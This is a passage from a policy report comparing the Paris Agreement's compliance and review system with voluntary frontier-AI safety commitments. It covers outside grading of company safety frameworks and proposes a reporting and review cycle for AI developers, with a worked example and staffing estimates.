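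The consent rule does not apply to missing reports, so the committee will contact a country that files nothing, even if the country objects. Oddly, the same country could file a very poor report and refuse to discuss it. The rule protects the few governments that don't want to file a decent report. Most probably do, and some might welcome the committee's help in finding money to fix the problems.

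The committee has not yet had to ask for anyone's consent because it has no agreed test for a serious case. It started with 11 review reports in autumn 2025. Before its March 2026 meeting, the secretariat randomly assigned 24 reports to members for a first analysis. Members compared notes and concluded they needed criteria. By the end of the July meeting, they had considered 43 reports, attended an extra training session and seen a database of issues raised by reviewers. They still had no criteria, and some members volunteered to work on them before September.

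The delay is understandable, because an inconsistency can hardly be called persistent until a country has had a chance to correct it, and the reviews so far cover only first reports. The first clear cases of persistent inconsistency are therefore unlikely before 2027 or 2028. Reviewers of the second reports will be able to check whether Portugal has labelled its climate finance correctly and whether Ghana has explained its waste data. The committee has already said it would help if review reports listed earlier recommendations that a country had not addressed.

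"Significant" is harder to define. A better test than the number of findings might be how much a mistake changes the national total, or whether it could reverse a conclusion about progress. Portugal's methane error in oil refining would not be significant by either measure. Ghana's unexplained policy savings might be, because its progress figure depends on them.

The committee is due to review its own procedures and send governments recommendations for adoption in November 2027, which will give them a chance to change these rules. It could ask governments to drop the consent requirement, or at least to let it publish a list of unaddressed recommendations without a country's approval. A country would find it hard to argue that such a list is a punishment, since the recommendations are already public.

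### The case for a committee that cannot punish

The reasons countries gave for being late are the best argument for the gentle approach. A fine would not give a ministry a working inventory system, and it would take money from a government already short of it. When a country lacks staff or funds, a committee that puts its officials in touch with a funding body can do more good than one that issues penalties. C2ES describes the committee's task as helping countries overcome obstacles without imposing penalties.

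As with the expert reviews, countries may be more candid when they face no penalty. Most governments that were silent in October 2025 had replied or filed a report by July 2026.

Governments also seem unlikely to vote for fines. C2ES's *COP30 Mitigation Ambition Reflections* (2026) notes that consensus at climate conferences has become harder to reach, partly because of geopolitical tension, tight budgets and the American withdrawal. COP31, for example, ended two days late without a cover decision. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported the failure to agree on a "pact", and Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blamed the European Union's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Governments also failed to agree on guidance about the features of NDCs, which might have made targets easier to compare.

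The older alternative is also disappearing, as the stricter Kyoto committee was concluding its work in November 2025, according to the UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025).

These arguments support a committee without penalties, but not all the limits on this one. Publishing the names of twelve countries would not take money from anyone, and it would not scare off governments willing to talk, since the list would include only those that had not replied. The committee also lacks resources for the gentle work it is supposed to do. It has repeatedly asked for the secretariat's legal division to be fully funded from the core budget, and it has relied partly on voluntary contributions from the EU, Japan, Switzerland and Norway.

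### Leaving the agreement

A country that does not want to report, answer questions or receive letters can leave the Paris Agreement by giving a year's notice. The United States gave notice in January 2025 and stopped being a Party a year later. The committee counted 195 Parties in October 2025 and 194 in March 2026.

The United States had submitted its new NDC before withdrawing, while the EU missed the deadline for its own, according to Climate Action Network's *Rich countries are breaking their 1.5C obligation* (2025). The committee's figures imply that the United States had also filed all its mandatory reports, so a failure to report was not why it left. In October 2025, 92 countries had filed all of theirs, and 13 more had done so by March 2026. That makes 105, but the committee counted 104, so the United States, which had left, must have been one of the 92.

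The United States left the Paris Agreement, which imposes no penalties, just as Canada had left the much stricter Kyoto Protocol. The US withdrawal weakens the claim that a lenient compliance system keeps countries in, and shows that such a system does not guarantee that a very large emitter will stay. Neither case shows how many other countries would leave if the Paris rules became tougher.

The notice period has some value, because it kept the United States bound by the agreement throughout 2025 and gave everyone a year's warning of its withdrawal. The Seoul commitments do not require notice, so an AI company could abandon them without giving any. It could also stop answering the Hiroshima questionnaire without telling anyone, and outsiders might not realize until its next report failed to appear.

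The United States has left the Paris Agreement and no longer owes reports under it, so the deadline of 31 December 2026 does not apply to it. In July 2026 the committee was concerned that the public registry still labelled some NDCs as "active" when they came from countries that were not Parties, including any that had left. Anyone looking up the old American target there could easily have mistaken it for a current commitment.

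## The Seoul commitments and the outsiders who graded them

Twelve of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, and at least six had not at the last count. No official body was checking, so watchdogs and academics graded the companies themselves. Unlike the UN's expert reviewers, they could call a company's promises inadequate. But most had only the companies' own documents to work from, so their grades are better evidence of what companies promise and disclose than of how the companies act.

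### Who published a framework

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. France had shifted the summit's focus to innovation and investment. Presentations on the companies' frameworks took place in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Most of the large American signatories still met the deadline. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris that week, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. The table below adds later counts by METR and by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the non-profit SaferAI:

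| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Framework by December 2025 at the latest | Magic, Naver, Nvidia |
| No framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| On neither list | IBM, Samsung Electronics |

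IBM and Samsung may have published something that neither METR nor SaferAI regarded as a safety framework. MiniMax and 01.ai signed on 7 February 2025, as MLex reported, only days before the commitment was due, and both missed the deadline.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers events up to 3 June 2026, reports that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework nearly 16 months after the deadline. The latest evidence on the other four companies comes from SaferAI's early 2026 update to its study.

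xAI's lateness had consequences. Its February draft included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds in tests of its hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. A draft binds nobody, so this was not clearly a broken promise. But anyone who had accepted the draft as xAI's answer to the Seoul deadline would have had the wrong idea of what the company would do. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

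### What passed for a framework

A framework could be published on time and still omit the risk thresholds and stopping conditions that companies had promised in Seoul. METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both kinds of halting condition: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

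Cohere's framework had none of the three. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere explicitly left out nuclear weapons and AI systems that replicate themselves, on the grounds that research on such risks is still immature. According to Hersey, Sara Hooker of Cohere told the Paris summit that other companies were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks". That view is scientifically respectable, but it fits poorly with the pledge about severe risks that Cohere had signed.

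At the same event, Lisa Soder of Interface, a policy research organisation, complained that the frameworks often used phrases such as "we may decide". SaferAI later examined this problem in detail.

### Sixty-five criteria

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard), and weighted the criteria by importance. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores.

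The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. The last column below gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks on every criterion:

| Dimension | What it covers | Range (per cent) | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks and how harm could come about | 7 to 32 | 16 | 47 |
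| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and thresholds to measure it | 5 to 28 | 17 | 39 |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 5 to 41 | 21 | 54 |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits | 7 to 49 | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | | 8 to 34 | 18 | 54 |

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and OpenAI was second with 33. G42 followed with 24, though the study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Cohere scored lowest with 8.

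The scores are very low, partly because the team deliberately chose an aspirational standard and partly because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that other industries built up over decades. The last column is more damaging, because it shows that a company could score three times the median by copying clauses its competitors have already published. The gap is widest in governance, which includes measures already familiar in banking, such as a board risk committee or an internal auditor. In risk analysis, even the best clauses combined score only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody yet has good methods.

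Stelling and colleagues' most important finding for anyone tracking promises is that vague commitments made it difficult to predict what companies would do or to determine whether they had kept their word. Most frameworks define thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift", where uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure from 20 to 30 per cent. The company could call this meaningful or not, and no outsider could prove it wrong.

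OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement shows that companies can be more precise. One criterion is a full generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but the disagreement would be about dates and test scores.

Some wording became vaguer over time. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its final framework. Neither company clearly justified these changes, but Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise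 to pause unilaterally.

Frequent revisions are a problem for graders too. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In its summary of Google DeepMind, SaferAI still praises the three councils that, according to the same study, the company's framework no longer names.

### Grading Meta's promise to stop

Meta's framework has one of the clearest promises in the group. If a model reaches the critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". SaferAI graded it under a criterion that asks whether a company:

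- commits to pausing development or deployment if it cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient;
- has a process, or a credible plan for one, to pause before the risk becomes unacceptable;
- explains how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 50 per cent, which on their scale means "moderately addressed", with important gaps. They accepted that the commitment was clear but objected to Meta's threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters Meta describes. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model arguably wouldn't uniquely enable the disaster, and the promise to stop might never apply.

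The deduction for that word is a matter of judgement. A lenient grader could treat it as a minor gap and award 75 per cent. A stricter one could award 25 per cent, arguing that the word defeats the purpose of the clause in a competitive market, where several companies often reach a similar level within months of each other.

xAI also got 50 per cent on the same criterion, which is a stranger result. It wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI called this heavily hedged, and its method is supposed to score "may" lower than "will".

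METR read some of the same documents differently. It listed Google DeepMind, but not xAI, among the companies with conditions for halting development, while SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10 per cent on this criterion. The results differ partly because METR recorded whether a clause existed, while SaferAI graded how good it was. SaferAI's criterion also accepts a pause in deployment alone, and METR did count xAI as having conditions for pausing deployment.

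The criterion is worth 3.25 per cent of the total score (20 per cent of 65 per cent of a quarter). Cutting Meta's mark from 50 to 25 would lower its total score by about 0.8 of a percentage point. That is small compared with the gap between Anthropic and Cohere, but it is about the size of Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, so small differences in rank are not reliable.

### The White House commitments

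SaferAI graded companies' promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what companies had done about eight earlier commitments. Seven companies made those commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, such as whether a company ran external adversarial tests, reported its models' limitations or took steps to protect children. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, sufficiently showed it had met. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

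The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60 per cent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks.

The security of model weights was by far the weakest area highlighted in the study, with an average score of 17 per cent. It had three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them, but they earned about eight. Those points all went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, leaving the other eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, with none.

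The eleven companies may be protecting their models without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Some signatories also do little model development, so they may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but argue that companies could still disclose more without harming their security or their business.

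A company may score well on an indicator for something it would have done without the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they had done about each one and whether they had changed anything as a result.

### The 2026 index

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026. It rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell, graded each company from A to F, and the institute published the averages. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

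The index draws on a survey of companies as well as public documents. According to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition. But the institute discloses less about its grading than SaferAI does. The experts decide for themselves how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed.

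Four of the nine companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no safety framework, yet the Future of Life Institute's summary shows only two Fs for safety frameworks, so at least two companies narrowly passed without one. The institute explains that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations. Those rules may well make models safer, but a reader would not expect them to count toward a grade for a company's framework.

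The index's most worrying finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when approaching a red line. Those pledges relate to the strongest promise in the Seoul text. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

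### How much a grade is worth

OpenAI's results show how much depends on the grader's choices:

| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety framework | White House commitments | Safety practices in general |
| Evidence | The framework alone | The company's public documents | Public evidence and a survey |
| Standard | Risk management in older industries | Public proof that the company acted | Seven experts' judgement |
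| OpenAI's result | 33 per cent | 83 per cent | C |

These results are consistent, since a company can publish proof that it tests its models and still have a framework that a nuclear regulator would find thin. But companies and critics can each quote whichever grade suits them. Climate reviewers at least share one set of reporting rules.

All three rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose, and a company may be safer or less safe than its documents suggest. SaferAI will give a low score to a cautious company whose lawyers dislike detailed promises and a high one to a company that writes a good framework and ignores it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, for example, earned 90 per cent for promising annual external audits, without having to show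 that any had taken place. Only a reviewer with inside access, such as METR had at Anthropic, can compare a company's public statements with its private ones.

The graders also have their own interests. A report full of good grades would not help the Future of Life Institute's campaigns on AI risk. This is less of a worry with SaferAI, because readers can check each score against the passages SaferAI quotes.

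### Naming names

Unlike the Paris system, outside graders can judge whether a promise is good enough and can name a company that has broken one without anyone's permission. On 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris AI summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the Seoul promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. By comparison, the Paris compliance committee had still not agreed by July 2026 to name its twelve silent countries.

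Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments give companies a reputation to lose, but only if governments and the public are watching. The results so far are mixed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the latest index, and five large companies answered the institute's survey. But Mistral had still not published a framework more than a year after The Midas Project named it, and xAI's final framework had weaker wording than its draft.

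Legal duties may have done more. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI (2025) updated its framework again on 30 December 2025, and the new version begins with a statement that it complies with California's law.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, though it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and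 must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The rules took effect in August 2025 and the European Commission's enforcement powers a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These laws are close to the Paris Agreement's approach, since developers still write their own promises but must publish them. California goes further than Paris in one respect, because a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. The threat of a fine makes the promises more serious, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to weaken the wording, for example by writing "may" instead of "will".

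## A reporting and review cycle for frontier AI developers

A reporting cycle for frontier AI developers could borrow the climate reporting system's codes for explaining missing data and its letters requesting missing reports, almost unchanged. It would need different tables, and its reviews would have to be much faster and go deeper. If all 20 Seoul signatories reported twice a year, reviewing their reports would take roughly 20 people working full time. Paying for the reviews should not be difficult, but no existing organisation has the membership, expertise and mandate to run the whole cycle.

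### How AI reporting differs from climate reporting

The Paris Agreement has 194 Parties, while the Seoul commitments have twenty signatories. Having fewer participants makes most of the work easier. Governments could spend half a day questioning each company, and a small office could track every promise. But each departure would matter more, because a single leading developer may account for a large part of the risk.

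The most serious difference is that AI has no common unit. The nearest thing it has to a tonne of carbon dioxide is training compute, the number of calculations it takes to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate models above a certain amount of compute. The thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only the initial training or later refinement and use as well, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Compute measures activity, but nobody has a factor for converting it into risk, equivalent to the emission factors used in climate reporting.

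Tests of dangerous abilities measure risk more directly, but they are less standardised. Changing the wording of a prompt can change a score significantly, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Low scores in a table would therefore be easier to interpret than high ones.

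AI models also change too quickly for a two-year cycle. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, capacity grows 11- to 64-fold in two years, but only two- to threefold in six months. Even a six-monthly report could miss an important model, so developers should also file a short update whenever they reach one of their thresholds.

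Secrecy is also harder to handle. An AI developer's most informative evidence may be how it trains its models, how fast they are improving and where its defences are weak, and disclosing this could help competitors and thieves.

Competition law restricts exchanges of commercially sensitive information between rivals, so competing AI developers cannot discuss their plans with one another as openly as governments can discuss their climate plans. An agreement between developers to delay a product could also look like a cartel. The legal risk is smaller if each company reports to a public body and never sees its rivals' unpublished plans. For the same reason, employees of one developer should not review another.

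The climate reporting system has a treaty, a permanent secretariat and a fund that helps pay for reports. The Seoul commitments have none of these, so companies would take part voluntarily unless governments required them to. AI reporting has the advantage that governments can compel companies, whereas no outside authority can order a sovereign state to file a climate report. California and the EU already require developers to publish or submit their frameworks.

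### Which climate parts carry over

| Part of the climate system | Carries over? | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Common tables | In altered form | Rows compare a company mainly with its own past |
| Codes for missing data | Almost as they are | A confidential entry names any outsider who has seen the evidence |
| Flexibility with a time limit | In altered form | It depends on what the model can do, and reviewers check the dates |
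| Expert review | In altered form | Inside access, and results in under three months |
| Peer questions | In altered form | Governments question companies, and outsiders can suggest questions |
| Follow-up of missing reports | Almost as it is | The names of late companies are published automatically |
| Ban on judging whether a target is adequate | No | |
| Consent before following up poor reports | No | |

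The table for tracking an NDC, in which each country chooses its own indicators, is a better template than the emissions tables. An AI version could have a row for every threshold in a company's framework. Other rows could be the same for every company because they record actions, such as how many outside testers examined a model and for how many days.

Chinese developers could use many of the same rows. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that their domestic commitments, like the Seoul text, cover adversarial testing for severe threats, transparency about what models can and cannot do, and internal safety organisation.

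The climate rules also require a country that adopts a better method to recalculate its earlier figures, so that the new method does not look like a change in emissions. AI developers often need new tests because their models reach the maximum score on the old ones. They could run each new test on the previous model as well and publish both scores.

Under the UNFCCC's rules, countries should use better methods to estimate emissions from their largest sources, which together make up 95 per cent of the total. AI developers cannot add up their risks in this way, so they would instead have to agree on a short list of priority risks, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

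The codes for missing data need only small changes:

- "NO" (not occurring) would mean that the developer has no model of the kind in question.
- "NE" (not estimated) would mean that it has not run the test.
- "IE" (included elsewhere) would mean that the result is in another document, with the page and date.
- "C" (confidential) would mean that a result exists but the developer is withholding it, with the reason and the name of any outsider who has seen it.
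- "FX" (flexibility) would mean that the developer has postponed the work until a stated date.

This list omits "NA" (not applicable) because some companies used that answer for whole sections of the Hiroshima questionnaire. An AI version should also drop the exemption for very small emission sources, since a developer cannot know that a danger is small before testing for it.

Under the climate rules, a country can give reviewers information in confidence if it explains why the information needs protection. The reviewers must keep it confidential even after the review has ended. The same rule could apply unchanged to reviews of AI developers.

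Flexibility makes sense for a young company with a small compliance staff, but a small company can still build a dangerous model. The flexibility should end when a model reaches a stated level of ability, regardless of its developer's size. It should never cover the thresholds or the plan for reaching them. Climate reviewers are not allowed to question a country's own estimate of when it will improve, but AI reviewers should at least record when a company has missed its date.

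Expert review needs the most change. Reviewers need to run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results, and they should be free to say that a threshold is too loose. Governments protected their climate targets from such judgement partly because they answer to their own voters, but an AI company's threshold sets a level of risk for people who never chose the company. The Seoul text already mentions outside assessment of whether a framework is adequate.

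The experts who review countries' climate reports serve in a personal capacity, and AI reviewers should too. The same team may not review a country twice in a row, which helps keep reviewers from growing too close to the country. This rule would be harder to apply to frontier AI developers because few people are qualified to review them, and a new team would need weeks to learn a developer's internal systems. Replacing half the team for each review would be a reasonable compromise.

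In an AI version of peer questioning, governments are the natural choice to ask the questions, since companies would have legal reasons to avoid questioning one another and little wish to be questioned in return. But governments may not be very diligent, as only seven Parties sent written questions before the climate session of June 2026. Researchers and campaigners could also submit questions, from which the chair would pick a few. The session should take place after the review report is available, whereas Ghana's took place before.

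An AI office could use the Paris compliance committee's letters about missing reports with little adjustment. UNFCCC's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee* requires the committee to be "facilitative in nature" and "non-adversarial", and the office could write to late companies in the same way. It should publish their names automatically, and follow up on unaddressed recommendations without asking for a company's consent.

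### A worked example

The table, finding and question in the example below are invented, but the facts come from Anthropic's policy and statements and from METR's reviews.

The commitment, in paragraph II of the Seoul text, is to monitor "how close a model or system is" to breaching a threshold, which here is Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

| Entry | Illustrative report of 31 December 2026 |
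|---|---|
| Commitment | Seoul commitments, paragraph II |
| Threshold | Twice the earlier rate of AI progress, observed or expected, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause |
| Indicator | Current rate of progress divided by the baseline rate |
| Baseline | 1, the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI |
| Latest evidence | Company's estimate in its August report: just below 2. METR's analysis of test scores in October: 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
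| Position | Threshold met in November, on the basis of expected progress |
| Gap code | C, for the exact estimate and much of the internal evidence. METR has seen both |
| Change since last report | From "not yet by a factor of 2" to met |

A company filling in this row would have to enter a figure instead of a phrase. The two figures in the row are not strictly comparable, however, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may not match Anthropic's baseline.

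Whether this threshold belongs under paragraph II is also debatable. The Seoul text covers risks that would be intolerable without mitigation, while Anthropic's threshold triggers stricter requirements, including an outside review. Each company should have to state which of its thresholds correspond to the Seoul promise.

A review finding could follow the layout of the climate ones:

- **Requirement:** Monitor how close a model is to the threshold (paragraph II).
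- **Problem:** The public version of the August report put the speed-up below 2 without giving an estimate or a range. The internal version put it just below 2 and accepted that the true figure might be higher.
- **Company's explanation:** Anthropic's reply would go here. It might say that precise figures could help other developers, the reason it gave for redacting METR's assessment.
- **Recommendation:** In the next report, publish a central estimate and a range, rounded if necessary, and separate observed progress from expected progress.
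- **Encouragement:** Use the same baseline as the outside reviewers, or explain the difference.

A government could then ask, "What have you changed since you concluded in November that you had met this threshold, and who outside the company has reviewed those changes?" With this question, the government would move on to paragraph IV, which covers what a company does when it reaches a threshold. Anthropic could answer without disclosing its training methods.

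Anthropic's next report would be due on 30 June 2027. If it arrived without an estimate, the reviewers would mark the recommendation as unaddressed, and the public register would show this beside the company's name. If no report arrived by the deadline, the office would write to the company the next day and add it to a public list of late companies after 60 days.

### How many reviewers it would take

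Twenty developers reporting twice a year would produce 40 reports. If each review needed eight experts, as a typical climate review does, the cycle would have to fill 320 expert places a year. The climate system has to fill about 560 and is well behind.

The table below converts these places into numbers of staff. It assumes that each expert spends three weeks on a review, including preparation and drafting, and works 44 weeks a year. A deep study is one like METR's at Anthropic, which took about 27 working weeks to answer a single question.

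| Arrangement | Working weeks a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Eight experts review every report | 960 | 22 |
| Eight experts review one report a year from each company | 480 | 11 |
| The same, plus two deep studies a year at each of the five most advanced developers | 750 | 17 |
| A deep study of four risks for every report | 4,320 | 98 |

The arrangement with 17 staff is probably the best value. An AI office could give each company's other report a simplified review like the climate secretariat's. This would add a little to the total.

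Seventeen staff would cost about 4.3 million Swiss francs a year, assuming 250,000 francs per person including overheads. By comparison, Switzerland plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the next AI summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The staffing estimate may well be too low, because AI companies can pay the same specialists far more.

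The climate review timetable would be too slow for AI developers. The secretariat and the country agree on dates at least 14 weeks before the review week. The review team then has two months to write a draft, the country has a month to comment, and the team has another month to finish. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the process takes about 32 weeks, so a review of a report filed in January would come out after the July report.

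A permanent team could skip most of the initial wait. It could spend three weeks on written questions and answers, one week on the main review and three weeks on the draft, then allow two weeks for comments and two for the final version. That totals 11 weeks, about as long as METR took to publish its review of the August report's section on automated research.

### Who should see the evidence

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes "differential disclosure", which means giving different recipients different information. Only governments would learn how a company trains and deploys its models, including models still in training. Governments, independent experts and other developers that file reports themselves would all receive risk assessments and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards.

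For example, only governments would receive the list of biological data used in training, but the other recipients would still learn whether tests showed that the model could explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen.

The scheme would suit a private channel between developers and governments, but the public would not receive the reports. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency, so a cycle based on their commitments also needs a published table.

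Sorting the information would be difficult too. Kolt and colleagues admit that a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and an advance in capability. Evidence about how much AI speeds up research is also hard to sort, because it both measures a risk and reveals a trade secret. Reviewers with full access could settle such cases one by one, whereas fixed categories would probably lead to disputes.

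Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from damaging incident reports before sharing them with other developers and experts, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess the source. Their more promising idea is that companies pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they report in good faith. This would give a voluntary scheme a penalty that companies had accepted beforehand. The deposit would have to rise with a company's revenue, since a flat sum large enough to matter to the largest developers would keep small ones out.

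Kolt and colleagues also warn that companies obliged to publish test results may run fewer tests. An "NE" code would reduce that temptation, because a skipped test would show up in the table. For companies worried about lawsuits, they propose legal protection for what is disclosed, with penalties for false reports if reporting becomes law. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would have to report, but the scheme still places heavy demands on developers.

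### Who could run the cycle

The OECD is the easiest place to start, because it already runs the Hiroshima questionnaire. However, some Seoul signatories are not eligible to take part, and political support looks weak. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders' texts from the June 2026 summit did not mention the Hiroshima process, although the OECD had updated the questionnaire only weeks earlier.

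The international network of AI safety and security institutes has more technical skill. In January 2025 it brought together nine countries and the EU's AI Office. It has since changed its name, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give such a network far more power. The institutes would oversee audits of models above a compute threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

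Reviewing company reports would be a smaller job, and some institutes already have access to the companies. The American institute has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But institutes belong to governments that usually want their own AI companies to succeed, and China was not in the network in early 2025. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluators outside the institutes.

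The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes all 193 member states. Before its first session in July 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that governments develop a global framework for evaluating frontier AI over the first two sessions. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session after July, in New York in May 2027. In consultations before the first session, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The dialogue therefore seems an unlikely place for governments to press companies on their thresholds. The UN's scientific panel, which has a three-year remit, could still use the reports in its annual assessment, much as the global stocktake uses national climate reports.

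The promises were made at the AI summits, so the summits are an obvious place to ask about them. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed a small permanent unit, supplemented by staff from each host country, and meetings between summits to track earlier commitments. They also proposed a separate track on advanced AI for about 15 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and the leading companies. This group would be well suited to questioning developers.

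Little of this has happened. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found that the summits still relied on an ad hoc secretariat, although governments had announced hosts through 2028. The next summit is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants AI governance to be "operational", and a reporting cycle would fit that aim.

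The non-profit Partnership on AI has already taken on part of the work. After the New Delhi summit, it promised in *Building Momentum* to track commitments from every summit in the series. Partnership on AI (2026) then announced a Global AI Progress Hub, due to open to the public in spring 2027, and a yearly independent report based on the hub. Organisations will describe their own actions on the hub, so it could serve as a register, but somebody else would have to check the evidence.

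Splitting the work among several bodies seems more practical than waiting for one to do everything. The OECD or Partnership on AI could keep the register and send reminders. Independent evaluators and government institutes could carry out the reviews, and governments could question companies at a meeting between summits. Chinese developers could file the same tables with a body in China, possibly the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China is setting up in Shanghai under an agreement that 29 countries have signed. The bodies would need to agree on a format but would not need a treaty.

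### Whether the climate model is too slow and too weak

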